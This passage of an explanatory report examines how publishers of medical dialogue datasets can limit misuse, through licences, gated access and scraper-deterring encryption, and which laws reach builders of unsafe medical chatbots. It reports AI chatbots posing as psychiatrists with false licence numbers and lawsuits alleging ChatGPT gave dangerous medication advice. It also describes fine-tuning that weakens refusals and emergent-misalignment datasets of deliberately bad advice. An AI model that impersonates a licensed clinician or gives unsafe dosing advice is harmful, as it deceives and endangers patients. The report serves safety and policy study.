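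Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who study AI and law, reported in late 2024 that people regularly broke the terms on AI models and their outputs, but that no model creator had sued for damages or a court order to stop. The only enforcement they found was some account suspensions. They doubted the terms' legal force, largely because the creators may have no copyright in the models or the outputs.

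Supporters of these licences can point out that a rule may work without lawsuits. The RAIL Initiative describes a licence as a way to tell potential users how the licensor wants them to use the material. A developer who reads "do not use this to advise patients without a clinician's supervision" may change the plan, and a company's lawyers may refuse to approve a product that breaks the terms. Such effects are plausible among careless developers, who add most of the risk from an open release, but nobody has measured how often they occur.

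A publisher can make the restriction more likely to work by repeating it inside the data file, for example in a field attached to every dialogue. The person who copied the files in the example would then have had to delete it deliberately. If they had left it in, the company's developers would have had it in front of them during training, and the company would find it much harder to claim in court that it never saw any terms.

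## Can access controls keep the data from careless or malicious builders?

Access controls can stop people from downloading a dataset on impulse, which may deter some careless developers. They do much less against a malicious builder, who can lie on a form, find a copy elsewhere or cheaply generate similar dialogues. Most controls on health data exist to protect the patients in the records, so reviewers check who applicants are and why they want the data, but rarely ask what a chatbot trained on it would tell other patients.

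### What each kind of control checks

The options range from a single click to analysis on somebody else's computer.

| Control | What the publisher checks | What the publisher still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through terms | Someone accepted the terms | Who it was |
| Automatic approval on a hosting site | The applicant has an account and gave contact details | Whether the details are true |
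| Manual approval on a hosting site | The stated name and purpose look plausible | Whether they are true, unless the publisher investigates |
| Request to the authors | The applicant's answers satisfy the authors | What happens to the data after download |
| Credentialed access | Identity, research background, training and a signed agreement | What happens to the data after download |
| Secure environment | Usually all of the above, plus everything the user takes out | How the user applies the approved results |

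Automatic approval keeps almost nobody out, but it gives the publisher a list of people who accepted the terms and downloaded the data, which makes a licence easier to enforce.

In a secure environment, researchers work on the provider's computers and can take away only the results that staff have approved. OpenSAFELY, an English platform for research on health records, has users write code on dummy data, then runs that code on the real records. *Synthetic data in medical research* (Kokosi and Harron, 2022) recommends synthetic data for this kind of preparation, because researchers can develop their methods while they wait for access.

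A secure environment, where staff check what users take out, works better for producing statistics than for training chatbots. A builder who trains a chatbot there will want to take out the whole model, which has learned from the dialogues. If staff refuse, even a careful hospital can't use its model. If they agree, preventing copies of the dialogues achieves little. However, staff could test the model's refusals and warnings before releasing it, which would protect patients more directly than any check on the builder's identity. Running such a service would be expensive for the publisher of a free dataset.

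### How PhysioNet's credentialed access works

PhysioNet is a repository of medical research data managed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most of its datasets are open to anyone, but some have access requirements. One of these is MIMIC, a large collection of de-identified patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* describes three steps for getting access to such datasets.

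1. **Credentialing.** Applicants submit information about themselves and their research. A member of staff checks that they have a legitimate interest in the data, and may email a referee who has to reply before the application can proceed.
2. **Training.** Applicants complete an online course on research with human data and submit the report. The course is free, even for people at other universities, if they register for it as MIT affiliates.
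3. **Agreement.** Applicants sign a data use agreement for the dataset.

In the ten-clause PhysioNet agreement, users promise not to identify anyone in the records, not to share access with anyone, to keep the data secure, and to use it only for lawful scientific research. They must state their general purpose, and if they publish results openly, they must publish the code too. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the user's obligations continue.

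None of the ten clauses covers the safety of a model trained on the data. A researcher could fine-tune a chatbot that never refuses a request, write a paper about it, publish the code and still comply with all ten. The limit to scientific research would stop a company from using the data to build a commercial product, whether or not the product was safe.

The required training covers the protection of research subjects and HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A publisher of medical dialogues could instead require a short course on how fine-tuning weakens refusals and how to test for the damage, though nobody has tested this idea. Careless developers are the most likely to learn from such a course, so requiring it may be a better use of an access control than trying to judge applicants' intentions.

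### Models and synthetic text made from real records

Under MIMIC's guidelines, users should treat any derived dataset or model as sensitive and share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source. A conversation that a language model writes from a MIMIC record therefore needs the same protection as the record, even if it is labeled synthetic, and so does the software that writes such text. In *Transformer models trained on MIMIC-III to generate synthetic patient notes*, Amin-Nejad, Ive and Velupillai (2020) released their models under credentialed access.

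The rule makes sense for privacy because a model can memorise and repeat parts of its training text. A note can also still describe one patient's unusual illness after every sentence has been rewritten. Researchers now rewrite records in bulk. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) covers about a million notes.

PhysioNet also recommends synthetic examples to people who want to illustrate a paper, since they can't print a real note without the patient's explicit consent. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the writer invents the example, because a close paraphrase of a real note would be derived data.

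Sending MIMIC records to an outside service's commercial model to generate dialogues counts as sharing the data. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) permits such services only if they retain no data, and strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own computers. PhysioNet says it can't verify what outside services do, so compliance depends on the researcher.

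PhysioNet's rule on derived models comes closest of all its rules to controlling misuse. It covers models trained on the data, so a company could not simply offer the public a chatbot trained on MIMIC. But it would block a carefully tested chatbot as well as a dangerous one. It also doesn't apply to NoteChat, which came from published case reports, or to MedSynth, which came from diagnosis codes.

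Derived models circulate outside PhysioNet. DeepInfra, a commercial hosting company, offers a language model trained on all of MIMIC's notes. The model's makers may have had permission or may have released it before the current guidelines, so its availability doesn't prove a breach. People use this kind of model to analyse text rather than to chat with patients, so it is better evidence that derived models spread than that they are dangerous.

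### Access terms for MedHarm and EmoTrack

MedHarm's makers promise to share its 1,100 dangerous questions with "qualified researchers upon request" once their paper, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, is accepted for publication. The paper lists the intended users as safety researchers, model developers and clinical governance teams. It also recommends access controls, documentation of the intended use, and a ban on using the questions to get harmful advice from deployed chatbots. It doesn't define "qualified", so whoever answers the requests will decide who qualifies.

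This arrangement suits MedHarm fairly well because few people need the collection for honest work. It would suit a set of ordinary consultations less well, since many more people could use those legitimately and the authors would have to judge each request.

Gating also kept independent researchers from measuring the safety of one medical model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* reports that the MedHarm team had planned to test another medical model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but left it out of the results because of an access restriction on Hugging Face.

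*EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) introduces CounselArc, a benchmark of 18,450 synthetic counselling sessions for testing software that estimates how depressed a client is. People must request access on Hugging Face and can download the files after approval. The terms limit the data to research and rule out clinical diagnosis, automatic triage and claims about real individuals.

The licence undermines these conditions. Wu and colleagues used CC BY-NC 4.0, partly to preserve the non-commercial terms of two datasets they had drawn on. Under that licence, the first approved user could repost the whole set, with credit and free of charge, on a page with no approval step. PhysioNet's agreement avoids this problem by forbidding users to share access, and a publisher who wants approval to control who gets the data needs a similar term.

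### How researchers published deliberately bad medical advice

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known training set of bad medical advice. The team generated the harmful replies with GPT-4o and initially published them as plain text, along with its financial and sports datasets, code and trained models.

A reader of a post by Turner, Soligo and colleagues objected that scrapers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, might pick up the files. The text could then end up in the pretraining data of future models without anyone having decided to use it. The reader thought harm was unlikely but saw no reason to take the chance. The team agreed and compressed the files into zip archives.

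Another reader doubted that this was enough, because an AI company's scraper may well open ordinary archives. The reader suggested encrypting the files and publishing the password next to them, as had been done with GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A person can read the password and open the file in seconds, but a scraper that processes millions of files probably won't. The later collection *Emergent Misalignment Organisms*, which includes bad legal and childcare advice, says the datasets it built on were password-protected to deter scraping, and it requires users to request access for the same reason.

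The exchange also led to a free tool for other publishers. According to *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers* (2025), setting up a download page with basic protection takes less than 30 minutes. The tool also adds a canary, a distinctive string of text that AI developers can search for if they want to remove a dataset from their training data. The announcement warns that sophisticated scrapers can get past the protection.

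All of these measures address accidental training, which is a reasonable priority because false medical text can affect a model even when it makes up a tiny share of the pretraining data. Encryption with a public password might also prevent a developer from merging the file into a medical training set by mistake, but it would not stop a person who wants a chatbot that gives bad advice.

### Does grading by realism suit a misuse concern?

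The UK's Office for National Statistics grades synthetic data on six levels by how closely it copies a real dataset, as Gonzales and colleagues explain. Data at the lowest level is based on a description of the real dataset, such as its column names and formats. It carries no risk of disclosing anything about real people, but it is only good for testing whether code runs. Data at the highest level is a near-replica that can stand in for the real data in an analysis and carries a greater risk of disclosure.

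Kokosi and Harron use a simpler division, into low and high fidelity, with birth records as an example. In a low-fidelity copy, the birth weights and lengths of pregnancy may each look right, but longer pregnancies no longer go with heavier babies. Such a copy is good enough for teaching. A high-fidelity copy keeps that relationship, so it is more useful for developing models.

A publisher can turn such a scale into release rules, with open access for crude copies and controlled access for faithful ones. PhysioNet's practice is broadly consistent with this. On 12 November 2026, it published a synthetic blood-pressure dataset openly and a benchmark made from MIMIC's clinical text under credentialed access (PhysioNet, 2026). Researchers can also get measurements of patients' voice recordings through PhysioNet, but they have to go to a separate service for the adult patients' raw audio (PhysioNet,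 *Latest News*, 2026).

Larger datasets are not always more tightly restricted. Gonzales and colleagues list two synthetic datasets from the US agency that runs Medicare. One covers 6.8 million invented beneficiaries and is in the public domain. The other covers only 30,000, but developers need permission to enter the test system that contains it.

A scale designed to measure privacy risk is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. Kokosi and Harron describe the risks that an intruder could identify someone in the data or learn something sensitive about a person from it. Neither risk arises in a conversation that a model invented without any patient's record, however realistic it sounds. The table gives a rough judgement of how five kinds of material would rate for privacy and for misuse.

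| Material | Risk to the privacy of real patients | Risk from a chatbot trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| File built only from column names and formats | None | None |
| Dialogues closely paraphrased from real records | High | Depends on the advice in them |
| Invented dialogues that clinicians have corrected | Very low | Low to moderate |
| Invented dialogues that nobody has checked | Very low | Moderate |
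| Deliberately wrong medical advice | Very low | High |

The two concerns coincide only in the first row, because a file of column names is no use for training a chatbot. The last row is the most dangerous to train on, but a privacy reviewer would have no reason to restrict it. Restricting dialogues by how realistic they sound could be even worse, because the sets that clinicians had corrected would probably score highest and require an access request form, while the careless ones stayed open.

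PhysioNet's new software for contributors checks a dataset for missing documentation, badly named files and possible identifiers before they submit it. It would not flag a dialogue in which a doctor tells a patient to take a double dose.

### Weak identity checks and copying after download

Checking identities is difficult even for an experienced repository such as PhysioNet. ORCID (2022), which gives researchers permanent identification numbers, reported that PhysioNet's staff typically reviewed about 350 applications a week. At ten minutes each, that would be 58 hours of work. In slides for an ORCID webinar, PhysioNet said there are "few good ways" to tell from a digital profile whether someone is a real person.

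PhysioNet responded by letting applicants link their ORCID records. A university or publisher can add a job or paper to such a record directly, which is stronger evidence than an applicant's own claim. In the first year or so, about 190 people a month linked a record, roughly one for every eight applications at the 2022 rate. For everyone else, staff had to rely on the application and the referee. Language models have since made convincing profiles and reference letters much easier to fake, so the problem has probably grown.

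A verified identity is also weak evidence that a builder will follow good practice. A doctor with a university email address and a long list of papers can still launch a chatbot without testing it.

After the download, the publisher depends on the user's promise. No repository seems to have published how often people pass on gated health data, and private copying would be hard to detect. The nearest figure is for theft. BIDMC's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022), an announcement from the hospital where MIMIC's patients were treated, reports that thieves took the health records of nearly 100 million people from supposedly secure storage over the period its researchers studied. That figure is a poor guide to leaks of synthetic dialogues, which contain no identities worth stealing. These leaks are more likely to come from a colleague who shares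 a folder or a user who uploads a copy for convenience.

Once someone reposts the dataset publicly, the original restriction is pointless. The publisher can ask the hosting site to remove the copy, but some people who have already downloaded it will keep it.

### Delay and exclusion

PhysioNet says that approval typically takes one to two weeks. It has often taken longer:

- In December 2020, PhysioNet (2020) stopped accepting applications for 18 days to clear a backlog.
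- In April 2022, PhysioNet (2022) warned of waits of up to 45 days.
- In June 2024, PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2024) announced "significant delays" after staffing changes.
- In June 2026, PhysioNet's notice of the same title (2026) repeated that warning in almost the same words.

A six-week wait is a nuisance for a funded laboratory but can end a student's project. PhysioNet also doesn't let teachers share credentialed data with a class, so each student needs separate approval.

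The data and the training are free, but approval is easier to get for people with an institutional email address and a referee who answers promptly. An independent developer, or a doctor at a small clinic that uses ordinary webmail, finds it harder to prove a legitimate interest. The researchers in the BIDMC announcement argue that more open sharing would bring in minority groups whom medical studies have neglected, and they want more databases in poorer countries. One of them, Celi, complains that in debates about privacy "no one hears the voice of the people who are not represented". They are discussing real records, but their argument applies at least as strongly to synthetic dialogues, which carry less risk to the people they are meant to represent.

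Since 2025, PhysioNet has blocked users in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, or with affiliations there, from certain datasets to comply with a US Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive personal data (*Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program*, 2025). PhysioNet says the block is not a judgement on anyone's work. Because it depends on location and affiliation, it doesn't stop a careless start-up in California, though it does exclude a hospital researcher in Shanghai.

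### Which dialogue sets are worth restricting?

Restricting one set of ordinary dialogues would have little effect while NoteChat and MedSynth remain openly available. A developer facing a two-week wait for access would probably download one of those instead. If every large set required approval, the delay might deter developers with no strong reason to fine-tune. But coordinating all the publishers would be hard, and any developer could still generate a substitute cheaply.

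Restricting access to a dataset that clinicians have corrected could even do harm, because careless developers would be the first to give up on the application and use unchecked data instead. Publishers should make the corrected datasets the easiest to get.

Requiring approval is much easier to justify when individual entries are dangerous, as in MedHarm, or when the advice is deliberately wrong. Few people need such data, they can usually explain why, and a delay does little harm to patients. The publisher should also ban redistribution and encrypt the data against scrapers.

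For everything else, a short form that asks for an email address and approves people automatically may be the best compromise. It excludes hardly anyone, and it lets the publisher send corrections to every builder if a clinician later finds dangerous advice in the dialogues.

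## Which laws reach the builder of an unsafe medical chatbot?

Many laws govern a chatbot offered to patients, though few cover the dialogues used to train it. Medical device law is the main one that can require evidence of safety before launch, but whether it applies depends heavily on the builder's stated purpose for the chatbot. State laws against posing as a clinician, consumer protection law and product liability mostly apply after launch, and they work best against an identifiable company with a known address and some money.

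A hypothetical small company in Chicago fine-tunes an open-weight model on MedSynth and offers the chatbot free on a website, where people in Illinois, California and Germany start using it. The fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, and nobody at the company has tested for that.

### Privacy law and the dialogues

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers only health plans, most doctors and hospitals, billing clearinghouses and their contractors. The Chicago company is none of these, and MedSynth's patients don't exist, so HIPAA doesn't apply to the training. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more organisations, but only when the data relate to an identified or identifiable living person. Neither law has special rules for synthetic data, so whether they apply depends on these general definitions. *Harnessing the power of synthetic data in healthcare* (Giuffrè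 and Shung, 2023) found no clear legislation on the use of synthetic data.

The answer changes if a hospital made the dialogues from real notes. HIPAA lets the hospital release records after removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, the hospital can have an expert certify that the risk of identifying someone is very small. Giuffrè and Shung warn that details outside the 18 kinds can identify people too.

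The GDPR is stricter. Turning the notes into dialogues is itself a use of patients' data and needs a legal basis, even if the dialogues identify no one. A dialogue that preserves one patient's rare illness and unusual history may still be personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone. That would help the Chicago company more than the hospital. Europe's data protection authorities said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so the company might also have to check what its model has memorised.

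Privacy law applies in full again once a patient in Germany types a question. The GDPR covers services offered to people in the EU, including free services, and using health data requires explicit consent or another specific justification. But these rules protect the patient's information and do little about bad advice from the chatbot.

### The European Health Data Space

The EU's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space comes closer to a rule against misuse. Under it, researchers and companies apply for permits to use health records, and Article 54 lists forbidden uses. One is developing products or services that may harm individuals or public health, including those designed or modified so that they "cause a risk for human health". This would arguably cover a medical chatbot with its guardrails removed.

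The regulation's definition of non-personal health data includes data that never related to a real person, which seems broad enough to cover invented consultations. But the ban in Article 54 applies to data obtained through the permit system, and the Chicago company downloaded MedSynth from a public page. The ban would matter more if someone used a permit to generate dialogues from European records. It would bind that person, but it is unclear whether it would also bind someone who downloaded the dialogues later. Most of the rules on these secondary uses don't apply until March 2029.

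### When is a chatbot a medical device?

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify. In 2016 Congress excluded some software, including tools that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. It also excluded some tools that advise health professionals, if those professionals can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. A chatbot that tells a patient how to treat her high blood pressure fits neither exclusion.

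The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a product's intended use objectively, from what the maker says, how the product is designed and how it is distributed. A footer reading "not medical advice" would do little to help a company whose website advertises an "AI doctor". The fine-tuning could also count against the company, because training a general model to take histories, name diseases and prescribe drugs is a design choice with an obvious medical purpose.

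If the chatbot is a device, the company will probably need FDA authorisation before launch, which means submitting evidence that the chatbot is safe and works. The agency can choose not to enforce its rules against low-risk software, but it is unlikely to do so for a chatbot that recommends doses. The FDA can also send a warning letter or ask a court to stop distribution. An injured patient can't sue under the device statute itself.

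General-purpose chatbots are a harder case because their makers can say that medicine is one of thousands of subjects they cover. The status of generative AI tools for mental health is also unsettled. An FDA advisory committee is evaluating whether they are regulated devices, according to *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the US law firm ArentFox Schiff.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives more weight to the maker's own words, defining a product's intended purpose by its label, instructions, advertising and other statements, along with the maker's clinical evaluation. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the Court of Justice decided under the earlier rules that a system for recording brain activity was not a medical device if its maker did not intend a medical use. In *Snitem* (2017), it held that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is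 a medical device. A chatbot sold for "entertainment" might therefore fall outside the regulation, unless its advertising or instructions contradict the label.

In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes. It falls into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess products in class IIa or above before sale. The Chicago company would also need a representative in the EU. These duties apply even if the chatbot is free, as long as the company supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

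### What the EU AI Act adds

A chatbot that needs an independent assessment as a medical device also counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Its builder must manage foreseeable risks, provide for human oversight and test the system's accuracy. Article 10 applies most directly to a dialogue set, because it requires training data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A builder who trained on MedSynth without any clinician's review would struggle to show that the data meets these requirements.

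These duties don't bind the Chicago company yet. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027 for medical devices, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone the start to August 2028. A second proposal, from December 2025, would leave most of the duties to medical device law instead.

Two other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, the builder of a chatbot has had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has banned deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban could apply to someone who uses a chatbot posing as a doctor to sell dangerous pills, but a careless developer would be unlikely to break it.

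The Act places separate duties on makers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the training process. Under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on ten thousand dialogues uses a tiny fraction of that.

### US state laws on posing as a clinician

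California's law is the most directly relevant to a model trained on doctors' lines. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends existing bans on falsely claiming a health licence to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the forbidden terms in its "advertising or functionality". It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can seek a court order. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*.

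A model trained on the doctor's side of MedSynth's conversations may introduce itself as a doctor, even if its builder never made that claim on the website. Because the law covers "functionality", the company could be in breach each time this happens. But a chatbot that says it is an AI and then recommends a double dose doesn't break this law, because the law regulates who the adviser seems to be and sets no standard for the advice.

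Illinois regulates the service as well as the title, but only for mental health. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is meant to protect people from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". According to the official synopsis of *HB1806* (2025), the bill that became the act, no person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Chicago company would break this rule by offering AI therapy, however good its chatbot was. The rule does not cover advice on blood pressure tablets.

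The penalties in the table come from *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey of statutes published by the app maker Veisund.

| State | What the law forbids or requires | Maximum penalty per violation | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 | The act gives no such right |
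| Nevada | AI may not claim to be a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor, or be programmed to provide mental health care | $15,000 | The act gives no such right |
| Tennessee | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 | Yes, through consumer protection law |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and operators may not sell users' data | $2,500 | The law gives no such right |

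Sources differ on how many states ban AI therapy. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, includes Colorado and Maine. Moen omits them, perhaps because that survey covers only laws whose official text Moen could read. California is on neither list, since its governor vetoed a bill on AI psychotherapy (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

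Moen counts twelve laws in eleven states that require operators of "companion" chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and tell users they are talking to an AI. But a chatbot that only answers medical questions may not count as a companion, and the referral requirement wouldn't cover an accidental overdose.

More state laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 100 state chatbot bills this year. Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

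### Consumer protection and product liability

Consumer protection law covers some cases that these statutes miss, because it applies to false claims about any product. If the Chicago company says its chatbot is "clinically safe" without testing it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general could sue. In 2025 the FTC ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a human lawyer. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims for software that summarised hospital patients' conditions. A builder who makes no safety claims is harder to pursue under consumer protection law.

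A product liability claim depends on whether the chatbot itself was defective. An injured patient might argue that the company failed to warn of known dangers, or that a safer design was available because the original model would have refused or warned the patient. Measuring the model before and after fine-tuning would give the patient useful evidence. The company's best defences would be that software is a service rather than a product, and that the patient ignored its disclaimers.

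At least one US court has rejected the first of these as a blanket defence. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over the suicide of a teenage user, a federal judge in Florida let a design-defect claim against a chatbot proceed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to scenarica's *the warning label*, the parties settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, so other courts are free to disagree.

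Under a new EU directive, product liability covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and harm can include medically recognised psychological damage. Someone who substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer, which could include a builder whose fine-tuning removes guardrails. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unlikely to cover the dataset's publisher because, according to its preamble, information is not a product.

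### Cases against chatbot operators

A Pennsylvania case is the clearest test of whether a company can practise medicine unlawfully through a chatbot. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May against the company behind Character.AI, describes a conversation between a state investigator and "Emilie", a character presented as a doctor of psychiatry. The investigator said he felt sad and tired. Emilie raised the possibility of depression, said it was within its remit to assess him for medication, and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

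The state's medical practice law covers offering to practise without a licence as well as practising, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. Whether a company "practises medicine" when its software plays a doctor is still untested. A company might also object that the law restricts speech. A federal appeals court recently rejected a similar challenge to New Jersey's licensing of out-of-state doctors who see patients by video, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*, but that case involved human doctors.

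The other recent suits mostly target OpenAI. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

| Case | Main claims | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Defective design | Settled after the judge let the claim proceed |
| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | Unlicensed practice of medicine | No ruling reported; the company is in bankruptcy |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | Defective design, negligence and related claims | Twelve cases coordinated in a San Francisco court since February 2026 |
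| *Winters v. OpenAI* | Negligence, unlicensed practice of medicine | Pending |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Consumer protection | Filed October 2026, pending |
| California v. OpenAI | Deceptive safety claims, public nuisance | Filed November 2026, pending |

The twelve coordinated cases mainly concern delusions and suicide, according to a National Law Review summary. Several newer suits are closer to the Chicago company's position because they concern ordinary medical advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers Winters's suit. Another report, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, describes an October suit by David Rosenthal, who says the chatbot helped him choose medications and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. In a third case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule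 for reducing the anti-seizure drug that kept their daughter alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a family's attempt to use California's law on AI and medical licences in a private lawsuit. Licensing boards enforce that law, so the family may have to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets some private plaintiffs sue over business practices that break other laws.

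Disclaimers will probably be a central dispute. OpenAI responded to Winters that ChatGPT was never meant to replace a healthcare provider and that it warns users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT alone, scenarica reports. Winters alleges that the safety disclaimers "faded" as he kept using the chatbot, according to ArentFox Schiff. If courts accept that argument, a single warning at sign-up won't protect a builder whose model stops giving warnings later in a conversation.

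None of these suits targets a small builder who fine-tuned an open-weight model on a dialogue set. The defendants are large or well-known companies, which are easier to find and can pay damages, although Character.AI went bankrupt. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that 40 attorneys general asked for safety and privacy protections in any sale, partly because a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's use. The company announced in December that a buyer had won the auction for the platform, subject to court approval.

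### Free, foreign and anonymous operators

Offering a chatbot for free doesn't necessarily protect its builder from liability. Neither California's law on health licences nor the Illinois rule on therapy mentions price. Consumer protection and EU product law generally require some commercial activity, but a free chatbot that collects data or promotes a paid version can meet that requirement. A volunteer who earns nothing from the chatbot is more likely to fall outside those two areas of law.

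An operator's location affects enforcement more than it affects which laws apply. The GDPR and the AI Act can both apply to companies outside the EU, and a US state can sue an operator elsewhere that serves its residents. Collecting a fine from an anonymous operator abroad is harder. Authorities may have more success asking app stores, payment companies and web hosts to cut the operator off, but the same chatbot can reappear under a new name.

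Enforcement is patchy even against operators that are easy to find. A month after Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a reporter for Spotlight PA, a local news organisation, tried ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Those on five sites, including Replika and Talkie, gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). On some sites the reporter had to write the doctor's description, so ordinary users wouldn't necessarily come across these characters. Still, the suit had evidently not led all of Character.AI's competitors to block false licence numbers, which a simple filter could look for.

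### Models on a user's own computer

The law is hardest to apply when the builder publishes the model's parameters and runs no service. Suppose the Chicago company closes its website and uploads the fine-tuned model with a note that it is for research only. That note weakens the case that the model is a medical device, particularly in the EU. California's law may still apply because it covers developers as well as deployers, but a board would have to show that the model's functionality includes the forbidden claims. A court could order the company to take the files down, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

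A patient who runs one of those copies at home is both operator and user. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and the state laws on therapy and false licences apply to those who offer a service to others. She breaks none of these laws by asking the model whether to take two tablets, and no regulator, company or clinician will see the answer.
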